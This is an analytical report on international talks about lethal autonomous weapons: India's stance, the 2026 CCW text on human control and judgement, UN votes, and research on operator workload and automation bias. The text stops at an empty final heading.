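The main public guidance is a framework for evaluating trustworthy AI in defence, which General Chauhan launched in October 2024. Foreign Secretary Vikram Misri cited it at the Conference on Disarmament in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *India warns against new arms race, urges preserving strategic stability* (2026). India also presented it at a side event in Geneva on the day of Charanjeet Singh's speech, and Singh suggested it could inform international discussions.

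The framework's principles are reliability, safety, transparency, fairness and privacy. An evaluator can look for all five in software, and they apply as much to a logistics program as to a weapon. A munition could be reliable, safe to handle and transparent about how it classifies targets, and still strike without anyone's approval.

No published Indian rule appears to require a person to approve each strike. India also does not seem to have published anything like the American Directive 3000.09, with its definitions and senior review. Indian commanders may well require approval for particular weapons, but outsiders cannot check this because armed forces usually keep their rules of engagement secret. Singh's remark of August 2025 is the clearest Indian statement in favour of approval, but it is not binding.

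### Harpy and Harop

India's Harpy munitions do not fit either of Singh's formulas, because nobody approves their attacks on radars or can call the munitions back. The Harop comes from the same Israeli manufacturer but carries a camera and a data link. Its operator can watch the video, choose the target and break off the attack, so people usually describe it as operator-controlled. Some descriptions also mention a mode in which the Harop homes on radar signals by itself.

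The table compares what Indian officials have said with how Harpy works.

| Indian statement | Must a person approve each strike? | Must a person be able to stop it? | Is Harpy compatible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh, August 2025: man remains in the loop | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Singh, May 2026: man is at least on the loop | No | Yes | No |
| Subramani, 2026: the commander takes the final decision | Only if "decision" means the strike | Not stated | Yes, if "decision" means the launch |
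| Charanjeet Singh, June 2026: responsibility stays with people | No | No | Yes |
| Harish, November 2026: judgement and oversight suited to the context | Depends on the context | Depends on the context | Probably |

Several explanations could reconcile Singh's words with Harpy. The munitions are old, and the air force may have retired them or may use them only under unpublished restrictions. Singh may also have thought that a person who chooses the search area and radar frequency is not "totally" out of the loop. But almost any weapon would meet that standard, because somebody always decides to launch it.

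Harop is easily compatible with all five statements when an operator controls it, but in its radar-homing mode it would raise the same problem as Harpy. The air force does not appear to have disclosed which, if any, of its loitering-munition attacks during Operation Sindoor went ahead without an operator's approval.

Harpy is also a fairly mild case, since it attacks only things that transmit like a radar. India could say openly that it accepts autonomous attacks on radars and rejects autonomous attacks on people. That would bring India closer to the ICRC, whose scheme treats the two very differently, and India could keep Harpy for missions away from civilians. None of the five statements makes this distinction.

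### From chairing the talks to voting on them

India helped start the formal negotiations in Geneva. Its ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill chaired the expert group in its first two years, 2017 and 2018, when the group drafted most of the eleven guiding principles. India (2024) told the CCW's annual meeting that it was a party to the convention and all five of its protocols. Many of the countries now demanding a new treaty outside the CCW have joined fewer of them.

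India has consistently preferred the CCW to any other forum. The convention's members include the major military powers, and India thinks they can balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns there. Because members decide by consensus, India can also block a treaty it dislikes, whereas at the UN General Assembly it has one vote among 193.

In December 2023, India was one of four states to vote against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons, along with Belarus, Mali and Russia. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to gather states' views, and India probably opposed it because it dislikes parallel processes. A year later, the Assembly adopted another resolution by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, and arranged a meeting in New York for May 2025. Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025) lists the three opponents as Belarus, North Korea and Russia; India was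 not among them and appears to have abstained.

In November 2025 India voted in favour of the resolution. India (2025) explained that the sponsors had tried to accommodate its concerns, and repeated that the CCW was the right forum. It abstained on one paragraph of the preamble because, in its view, human rights law was outside the committee's remit. This objection has practical consequences because the law of war governs armed conflict, while human rights law also covers police who might use an autonomous weapon against a crowd. Human Rights Watch prefers the General Assembly partly because states can discuss such cases there.

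India went from voting "no" to voting "yes" in two years, but the resolution it supported did not commit it to a treaty. It has been cautious about the international summits on military AI, and does not appear to have endorsed the declarations issued at The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. In June 2026, Charanjeet Singh said that initiatives by smaller groups of states should "reinforce and enrich" the established forums, and warned of competing rulebooks. India has still worked with the organisers of those summits, co-sponsoring the June meeting that the UN's disarmament office held with the Netherlands and South Korea.

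### India at the 2026 meetings

When the expert group began its last session on 31 August, India supported human judgement and control as the benchmark for applying the law of war to these weapons. Most of its detailed proposals concerned which weapons the text should cover. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, India insisted on describing a lethal autonomous weapon as one that engages a target "with lethal force". It was then willing to delete a clause that kept weapons within the description even if their use killed nobody.

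This wording could matter if a weapon like Harpy dived on a radar with no crew nearby. The chair's draft would not have excluded the weapon just because nobody died. Under India's version, a government could argue that force against an unattended machine is not lethal, and its critics could reply that a warhead able to kill people is lethal wherever it explodes. India wanted to leave "lethal" undefined because states had never agreed on a definition, so its text would not have settled the argument. The United States proposed the same phrase as India, and Russia wanted the narrower "causing death to a person".

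India also preferred to describe the weapons by what they were "designed to" do. Switzerland objected that this would focus on a weapon's stated purpose rather than its actual abilities. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon has the same weakness. India told the group that the phrase "designed to" was negotiable.

The delegation asked for a further paragraph to protect peaceful uses of the technology. It argued that the draft referred to "technological components" as well as weapons, and that many of these components have more civilian uses than military ones. A camera and an image-recognition chip, for instance, can guide a munition or inspect a bridge. The chair replied that the existing guiding principles, one of which protects peaceful uses, remained valid.

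The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. At a preparatory meeting the following week, India called the agreed elements "a strong and carefully balanced foundation" and asked the review conference to endorse them, according to the United Nations' transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. India also wanted the next mandate to give the group enough time "to continue deliberations", and suggested that states use the meetings to compare how they were applying the elements at home. Austria argued that another mandate for discussion would not resolve anything, and wanted negotiations on a protocol.

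The outcome of the November conference was closer to India's preference than to Austria's. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing themselves to binding rules. This gave India more time in the forum it prefers and left the legal form open. But elaborating an accord sounds closer to drafting one than do the deliberations and exchanges of practice that India described in September. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents of binding commitments and does not mention India.

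### The charge of obstruction

In May 2025, Human Rights Watch accused India, Israel, Russia and the United States of exploiting the consensus rule to "repeatedly block proposals to negotiate a legally binding instrument". Its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (November 2026) repeated the complaint about "some states" without naming any.

India was among the states that wanted to keep the word "lethal". In *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, Varella (2025) suggested that some of these states might be trying to prolong the debate or to get rules that covered very few weapons. She also reported that 42 states, including Pakistan but not India, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's text. Pakistan joined a similar statement in August 2026, again without India.

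The record supports the charge that India has helped to delay a treaty. After more than a decade of talks, India was still asking for time to deliberate. But the record does not show that India negotiated in bad faith. India offered compromise wording in August, accepted the report in September and urged others to endorse it. Russia and the United States also oppose binding rules, so nobody can tell from the outcome whether India would have blocked a treaty by itself.

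India explains its position first in terms of security. It told the September meeting that states "inhabit different security realities" and that an instrument had to take everyone's concerns into account. India has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan, and Pakistan sent waves of drones at it in 2025. If India accepted a ban and its neighbours did not, its soldiers would be in more danger. Pakistan's readiness to negotiate weakens this argument, since a treaty might bind both countries. But the argument is stronger with regard to China, because the narrow ban that China has proposed would hardly affect its forces facing India in the Himalayas.

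India has taken a similar view of landmines. It abstained on the 2025 UN resolution on the landmine ban, although it said it supported the eventual elimination of anti-personnel mines. It cited the defence needs of states with long borders, and said effective alternative technologies would make elimination much easier. It follows the CCW's mines protocol, which restricts these weapons without banning them. The ICRC modelled its proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people on the definition of an anti-personnel mine, so India's record on mines suggests it would accept limits on these autonomous weapons more readily than a prohibition. India might even consider autonomous guns that guard borders an alternative to mines, though it has not said so.

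Access to technology is the other main reason. After India's nuclear test in 1974, supplier countries created the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and further export controls followed. Indian officials worry that rules on autonomous weapons could lead to similar restrictions on AI. Charanjeet Singh asked for "equitable access" for developing countries. India had earlier told the expert group that states should avoid stigmatizing technologies that can reduce poverty.

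A ban on machines that target people would not by itself stop anyone from selling India computer chips, but the worry that a treaty could restrict such sales has some basis. According to a United Nations transcript of 3 September, Armenia regretted that the draft did not address transfers of military technology with autonomous capabilities, or the risk that buyers would divert it. A future treaty could include controls on both, and suppliers might apply them to civilian components as well.

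*Rules about LAWS*, an October 2026 opinion article in the Hindustan Times, drew the opposite lesson from the history of export controls. It argued that India should lead in building a framework, by consensus and with like-minded countries, before armies make autonomous weapons part of their doctrine. Countries that wait may have to live with rules that others wrote, as India did after 1974. The paragraph on peaceful uses that India requested in August would address its concern about technology more directly than postponing a treaty would. But that paragraph would not address China's weapons. For that, India would need China to accept a much broader definition than China has offered so far.

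## What states have agreed about human control

The elements that India asked the review conference to endorse require control and human judgement, so that the use of a lethal autonomous weapon complies with the international law that applies in armed conflict. They do not require a person to approve each strike. In the expert group's final week, governments argued over whether people must be able to exercise that control during an attack or can exercise it entirely beforehand. Even Norway and Pakistan, which wanted stricter wording, accepted that control need not be constant.

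Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, said afterwards that it had met formally for 30 days over three years, according to a United Nations transcript. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes how he stopped the clock on the evening of Friday 4 September and delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. The official date of adoption remains 4 September.

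The UN's disarmament office lists the final report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, after drafts of 7 July and 3 September (UNODA, 2026). Commentary on the drafts can mislead because the paragraph numbers changed. The measures of human control were paragraph 38 in the chair's suggestions early in the week, 37 in his draft of 3 September and 36 when Turkey cited them on the last evening. By then legal reviews were paragraph 37, and the description of the weapons was still paragraph 25.

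### What the text rules out

Paragraphs 31 to 34 mostly restate existing law. They prohibit weapons that cannot comply with the law of war and allow the use of others only in accordance with it. For example, an army that had a munition that could not tell an ambulance from an armoured car under any conditions would already be breaking the law if it used it around ambulances, so a ban on that munition would not take away any lawful option. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people would have taken away some lawful options, and it does not appear to be among the agreed elements.

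The chair also removed a paragraph that covered manufacturing, among other things. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript, he explained on 3 September that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, while "should" risked weakening obligations that states already had. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but did not block the text over it. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version contains no references to design or development. A rule on use applies only once an army is ready to fire the weapon, and by then a government may have spent billions on it.

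Legal reviews could catch a bad design earlier. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. Turkey, the United States, Israel and India are not parties. Turkey stated for the record that each state would conduct the reviews in paragraph 37 according to its own obligations, so it does not read the paragraph as extending the protocol's duty to non-parties. The United States still reviews its weapons under its own policy.

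According to Human Rights Watch, Russia and the United States insisted on changes that weakened widely supported provisions. The final text no longer mentions ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Armenia had welcomed the safeguards on reliability a day earlier. Removing traceability weakens the already limited means of checking compliance. The text still requires that people can understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. The chair had chosen "can" because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. A government could argue that a good manual satisfies this requirement, even if the officer who launches the weapon has not read it.

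Human Rights Watch also objects that the text now covers only the law of war, where earlier drafts referred to all international law. The chair described the scope more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Norway had said that similar American wording would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in armed conflict. The change is therefore probably smaller for soldiers than Human Rights Watch suggests, but the text leaves out police who use an autonomous weapon in peacetime.

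### Which weapons count

Paragraph 25 describes the weapons covered. The expert group's working draft of December 2025, the *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), had described a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target". India and others preferred a description based on what a weapon was designed to do. The ICRC (2026) urged states not to narrow the description, which it considered the foundation for everything that followed.

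On the last evening, the chair recorded how the group understood the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, he said that the words "is capable of" applied to the whole description. He added that a system's intended purpose or primary function made no difference, and that the group had considered proposals worded in those terms but had not adopted them.

A loitering munition that recognises truck-mounted rocket launchers by camera might have two modes. In its normal mode, the operator picks each target on a screen. In the other, which the army that bought it leaves switched off, the software picks targets by itself. The American directive defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is intended to do, so the Pentagon could classify this munition as semi-autonomous. Under the chair's reading, it is a lethal autonomous weapon even when the operator chooses every target.

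This reading stops governments from avoiding the rules by understating what a weapon can do. It also covers many weapons that people control closely. That does little harm while the rules only require control, but it would matter if a later treaty banned some of these weapons outright. The reading does not settle how to treat a munition that lacks the second mode but could gain it through a software update.

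The paragraph also distinguishes a "specific group of targets" from a class of targets. The chair explained that a specific group is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined. For example, if a reconnaissance drone films four rocket launchers in an orchard and an officer sends four munitions to destroy them, the officer has chosen the group, even if the software assigns each munition to a launcher. If the officer instead orders the munitions to attack any launcher of that model within ten kilometres, the software determines which objects to strike, and the weapon falls within the description.

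The two readings are hard to reconcile because whether a group is specific depends on the orders for a particular attack, while capability is a property of the weapon. The munitions over the orchard could also search for targets by class if ordered to, so they seem to count as autonomous weapons under the capability test whatever their orders that day. The exception may then cover only munitions that can attack nothing but a specific group.

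A chair's statement is not part of the adopted text, but it is good evidence of what delegates thought they were adopting. The chair invited comments, and only Turkey's delegate spoke. She began by saying that she would not talk about paragraph 25, then stated for the record that the paragraph's description of the weapons does not prejudice future understandings.

### Control that need not be constant

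For most of the negotiations the phrase was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", meaning that the control people need depends on the circumstances. The Lieber Institute notes that the United States consistently opposed both this phrase and "meaningful human control". Israel objected that joining judgement and control in one phrase encouraged people to read it as ongoing control over the weapon. The chair offered to reverse the order, and both he and Turkey used "control and human judgment" at the end.

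The United Nations (2026) transcript of an earlier session shows why delegations fought over the reversal. Pakistan argued that if only the judgement is expressly human, someone could claim that a machine was controlling itself. Norway was sceptical of reversing a formula that it already considered a major concession. The United Kingdom supported the change because control over a weapon also includes technical and institutional measures, so human judgement is the part that must be preserved.

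Ireland wanted people to remain able to act on their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that this seemed to demand constant control, which it said contradicted the idea of autonomy and was impossible in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Norway, which broadly supported Ireland, took the words to mean only that if the law requires a judgement at some point, people must be able to apply the result to the weapon at that point. Norway's proposed text stated that it did not imply "constant direct human control".

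The ICRC said the law of war requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which they can do by limiting where, when and against what the weapon operates. It agreed that the law does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself.

The main disagreement was over whether a judgement made before launch is enough. The chair had suggested that people may exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the anticipated effects that the use will comply with the law. Israel objected that this could require a human determination for each use when measures adopted earlier might suffice. Norway and Pakistan thought the wording was too weak. Pakistan warned that a state could fulfil its whole duty by making one honest assessment in advance, whatever power it then had over the weapon. It distinguished care, a standard of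 conduct, from capacity, the ability to act.

Suppose a commander sends the rocket-launcher munition along twelve kilometres of valley road for ninety minutes. At two o'clock no civilians are on the road, and the commander reasonably concludes that the attack will be lawful. Twenty minutes later, buses full of refugees turn on to it. The commander's earlier judgement is enough under the reading that Pakistan feared. Under Norway's, the commander must reconsider on learning of the buses and be able to make the munition act on the new decision. Norway's reading protects the refugees much better, but it still does not require anyone to approve the strike.

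Paragraph 36 lists measures for exercising control. In the version under debate, people would assess the situation within a responsible chain of command, and could limit the types of target and the duration, geographical area and scale of the operation. The ICRC considered all of these measures necessary in every case and pointed out that they were already general and contained no figures. Canada did not consider them obligations that must all be met, and Israel called them practical tools that might help in some circumstances. Norway thought the chair's opening sentence "quite clever" because it did not specify whether the measures were mandatory or optional. This ambiguity helped the group reach consensus, but it also allows a commander who skips a measure to claim compliance.

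Nigeria and Norway asked the chair to restore an explicit limit on the number of engagements. Norway explained that a weapon could carry out a set number of attacks and then need some kind of reauthorisation. If the limit were one, a munition able to strike several times would need a person's permission for every strike after the first. This proposal came closer than any other in that debate to requiring approval of each strike, but its supporters did not specify a number.

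Before states adopted the text without a vote, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgement do not require people to control a weapon directly and continuously throughout its use, according to the United Nations transcript of the last evening. Norway took the same position and recalled that the chair's July draft had contained a similar clarification. Turkey also read paragraph 36(d) as permitting autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand.

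In the rest of its statement, Turkey went much further. It said that the references created no new legal standards, and that "must" in the text reflects only obligations a state already has. It did not accept that these formulations were customary law, which would bind states whether or not they had joined a treaty. It also maintained that the group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Turkey's reading does not settle the text's meaning for other states, but a government that joined consensus on this understanding will not easily accept that it promised more.

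### Three standards and one munition

The example of the munition over the valley road shows how the American standard, treaty supporters' preferred standard and the September text differ in practice. In this example, the munition's data link works and there is a village at one end of the road.

| Question about the munition | Meaningful human control | Appropriate levels of human judgment | September 2026 text |
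|---|---|---|---|
| Must a person approve the strike on each launcher? | Not in most versions | No | No |
| What must people understand? | How it recognises launchers, where it fails and what is on the road | How to operate it, from training and controls that show what it is doing | Its use and anticipated effects must be understandable |
| How long and how far may it search? | Only as far as people can foresee the possible strikes | As long and as far as the commander intends | Depends on context, with no figures |
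| Must someone be able to stop it? | Yes, in time to make a difference | Only if it belongs to the operator-supervised class | States disagree |
| Who is responsible? | People who knew its limits and accepted responsibility | Those who authorise and operate it, with appropriate care | People, under existing law |
| Whom does the standard bind? | Nobody yet | The Pentagon, which can change it | Nobody |

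Under meaningful human control, the commander would have to know whether the software mistakes a timber lorry for a launcher, and someone would have to watch for changes such as the buses. The village would be a reason to shorten the search or end it well before it reaches the houses. Some supporters also want an operator to approve each attack shortly before it happens, but the requirements that Article 36 helped to develop do not include this.

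The American rules on testing, training and senior review are more specific than anything in the September text. But once the munition is in service, they would let the commander search for six hours instead of ninety minutes, provided that the munition could keep to that limit and the law of war allowed the mission.

The September text would require the commander to take the village into account, and it lists the kinds of limit that would help, but it sets no minimum distance from the village. An Austrian officer who stood ready to abort the attack and an American officer who relied on limits set before launch could both claim to comply. Their governments could therefore both accept the text without settling their disagreement.

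### Two years to elaborate an instrument

States at the review conference that opened on 16 November had to decide what the group should do next. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots wanted states to negotiate a protocol within a year. The United States preferred five years of work on non-binding guidelines. Russia had said in September that the group should remain "a forum for discussions". China asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

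According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave the group 2027 and 2028 to work on an instrument and advise states on its legal form. The instrument could be a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require one.

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that, according to the conference's Swiss president, participants compromised on the verb "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, used "elaborate". Neither "develop" nor "elaborate" rules out a treaty. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and states adopted a binding one five years later. But that committee's mandate specified a convention from the start, while the Geneva mandate refers only to an instrument.

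By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations, including 70 of the 128 parties to the CCW. That majority might have won a vote, but under the consensus rule a single party's objection could prevent negotiations from starting. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report that relies on the Guardian, describes Russia as actively obstructing stricter limits by drawing out talks that lasted until the morning of 21 November. Ukraine, whose war has done much to speed up the development of these weapons, was among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

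The need for consensus also put pressure on states that opposed a treaty. The group's mandate was about to expire, and the group would have ended without agreement on a new one. Russia considers the CCW the best forum for the subject and any other forum counterproductive, so Russia would have fared badly if the group had collapsed and treaty supporters had gone to the General Assembly. This may help explain why opponents of a treaty accepted a mandate that keeps one possible.

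Nakamitsu called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible, although Guterres had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate". The praise and the criticism are both fair, since the group has moved from collecting elements to developing an instrument, and any party can still object when the group has to settle the instrument's legal nature in 2028.

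### The votes in New York

Support looks much stronger in the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament. The ICRC described this as a call to negotiate an instrument. The full Assembly votes after the committee, and its totals can differ because some delegations miss one of the two votes.

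| Vote | States in favour | What the resolution sought |
|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, December 2023 | 152 | A report on states' views |
| Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | Consultations in New York in 2025 |
| First Committee, November 2025 | 156 | Completion of the Geneva elements "with a view to future negotiation" |
| First Committee, October 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

The vote totals have not risen steadily, and the committee figures are not strictly comparable with those of the full Assembly. But support held as governments were asked to vote for more demanding texts. Stop Killer Robots (2025) stressed that the 2025 text linked the Geneva work to future negotiation.

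These votes commit governments to less than the number 163 suggests, because General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and a state can vote for an instrument without agreeing to any particular rule in it. The 76 states that had endorsed moving to negotiations by September better indicate how many governments want to start writing a treaty soon. Supporters could negotiate one outside the CCW, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions, but would probably have to do so without Russia or the United States.

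### Military AI summits and nuclear weapons

Governments have also discussed human control at summits on the responsible use of military AI, which cover decision-support systems and logistics as well as weapons. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a general call to action that the United States and China endorsed. About 60 governments, not including China, endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only about a third of the governments present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. None of these documents is binding. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks on autonomous weapons with the broader discussions on military AI.

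Some governments have been much more explicit about nuclear weapons. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to "maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use them. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia does not appear to have made an equivalent public commitment. The 2022 and 2024 statements are political, and nobody can inspect another country's command system to check that it complies.

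The nuclear promise comes closer to keeping a human in the loop than anything in the September text, because it requires a person to decide on each use. It is also easier to give, since a head of government may never face such a decision, while an army that launches hundreds of drones in a night would need operators for every one to keep the same promise. A government also has little to gain from letting software start a nuclear war, but it may see a real advantage in a munition that attacks a rocket launcher without waiting for permission. In Geneva in March 2026, the American delegation rejected the term "human control", which its government had accepted for nuclear weapons four years earlier.

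## Whether a person can supervise a weapon at machine speed

The power to approve or stop a strike protects people only if somebody can use it in time. An operator with full authority and a working abort button can still have too little time to think, or rely too heavily on the software to question its output.

### Seconds per target

Suppose a warship's radar detects a missile 15 kilometres away, approaching at 300 metres a second. The missile will hit in 50 seconds. The radar needs a few seconds to establish a track, and a gun that is effective only within 1,500 metres can fire only in the last five seconds. That leaves about 40 seconds, in which one officer can probably make one decision, especially if the captain has already told the crew what to treat as hostile.

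Drones are slower but come in larger numbers. Twenty drones detected 2 kilometres away and flying at 50 metres a second arrive in 40 seconds. A person who has to approve each shot has 2 seconds per drone. If a proper check takes 10 seconds, that person can check four drones, and the other sixteen reach the ship. Letting the gun fire by itself may save the ship, but a supervisor still has only 2 seconds per drone to notice that one of the twenty is friendly.

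Defence against missiles and drones is the most widely accepted use of autonomous firing because of these numbers. The crew could die waiting for approval, and the target is an object whose speed and course are strong evidence of its purpose. Human control then depends mainly on the captain's earlier decision to switch the gun to automatic, and only a little on what a sailor can do in the final seconds. The case for autonomous firing is weaker for a battery beside a city, where falling debris can kill people and airliners fly nearby.

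Automation can also leave people more time to decide. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected the Bullfrog, which tracks drones and automatically aims firearms at them, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*. If software does the aiming, a person may only need to decide whether to fire. Paul Scharre, an American analyst of autonomous weapons quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that for many weapons a person could authorise each target without much delay, because nobody would have to steer. That works for a single missile at 15 kilometres but does not help much with twenty drones.

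### How many drones one person can handle

Attack drones raise a similar problem for the side that launches them. Researchers who study how people work with robots estimate the number that one person can manage, called the fan-out, with a simple formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a drone can safely work without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to deal with it once. If neglect time is 60 seconds and interaction time is 10 seconds, the formula gives seven drones per operator. While the first drone works by itself for 60 seconds, the operator spends 10 seconds on each of the other six, and then the first needs attention again.

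Combat shortens neglect time because the situation around each drone changes faster. It also lengthens interaction time because the operator has to work out what has changed. The figures below are invented, but they show how quickly the number of drones one operator can supervise falls.

| Situation | Neglect time | Interaction time | Drones per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol over empty ground | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 7 |
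| Civilians moving nearby | 20 seconds | 10 seconds | 3 |
| Civilians nearby and poor video | 20 seconds | 20 seconds | 2 |
| Same area, under fire | 5 seconds | 20 seconds | 1 |

The operator's condition also affects supervision. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists injuries, bad weather, broken equipment and mental exhaustion among the stresses that distinguish military robots from civilian ones. It also notes that operators who trust a machine too little often add to their own workload.

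Even seven is optimistic, because the formula assumes that drones need attention one after another. Seven loitering munitions that reach the same convoy will probably all find targets at once. With a human in the loop, the seventh munition circles for a minute before the operator gets to it, and its target may escape. With a human on the loop and ten seconds to abort each dive, the operator has time to check only one munition, and the other six attack unchecked.

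Better automation does not necessarily make attacks easier to supervise. A drone that avoids hills and holds its course takes less attention to fly, but someone should still check what it is about to hit just as often. An air force can therefore truthfully claim that one person flies seven drones, even if that person could not responsibly supervise seven attacks.

### The Patriot shootdowns

An operator with enough time may still defer to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow wrong advice, or they may fail to act because the system gave no warning.

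The standard military example comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 23 March an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. On 2 April another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the automated tracking of aircraft and in the system that identifies friendly ones, and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

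After the Tornado was lost, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. In the second accident, an officer known as the tactical director ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare, but the order set off an automatic engagement. John Hawley, a psychologist who studied Patriot for the Army, concluded that the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

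Automation bias is therefore only part of the explanation. In the first case, the crew had little time to challenge the software and little independent information to do it with. In the second, the director mainly misunderstood what his own order would do, rather than accepting bad advice. The Army had put a person back in the loop after the first accident, but in the second that person fired the weapon unintentionally.

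People can also be wrong to overrule a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. They call such mistakes algorithm aversion. Proposals to make operators distrust software more should account for the additional errors of this kind that could follow.

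### Experiments on automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023, published in a journal in 2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds to classify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds an adviser then offered an identification, and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was a human analyst or an algorithm, fully tested or still in testing, and right or wrong.

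Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated rate of changing was 20 per cent for people with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

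The pattern is statistically significant, but the differences are modest. It also concerns changes of mind, which are mistakes only when the advice is wrong. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than the 2.5 expected from guessing, so taking advice was often sensible.

Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. For the main test they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see whether the algorithm was wrong. Across all trials in these rounds, including those in which the algorithm was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated that when the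 algorithm was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets did five easier rounds each and received algorithmic advice in 44 per cent of rounds, which makes about 519 trials with such advice. The study counts nearly as many, 516, so it seems to include trials in which the algorithm agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right from the start and kept the same answer would then count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's first answer.

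The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, though the researchers cannot prove that training caused it. Real supervision may be harder than the experiment. The participants gave their own answer before they saw the algorithm's, whereas an officer reviewing a list of proposed targets sees the machine's answer first. The experiment's algorithm was also wrong about half the time, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation. An officer who has seen a system get the last two hundred targets right has good reason to trust it, and may be less likely to catch its next mistake.

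Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to distinguish simulated enemy fighters from civilians. Participants reversed their identifications and their decisions to kill when a robot disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort. The task did not involve weapons, but a tired officer with a long list of targets faces the same temptation to avoid that effort.

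Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested paid online workers or people doing unfamiliar tasks. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did work in their own field. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a computer could understand morality, and none reported following its advice blindly. But those who defer to a machine may not notice that they are doing so, and people are more likely to doubt a machine's advice on a moral dilemma than its routine identifications.

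### Lavender and Maven

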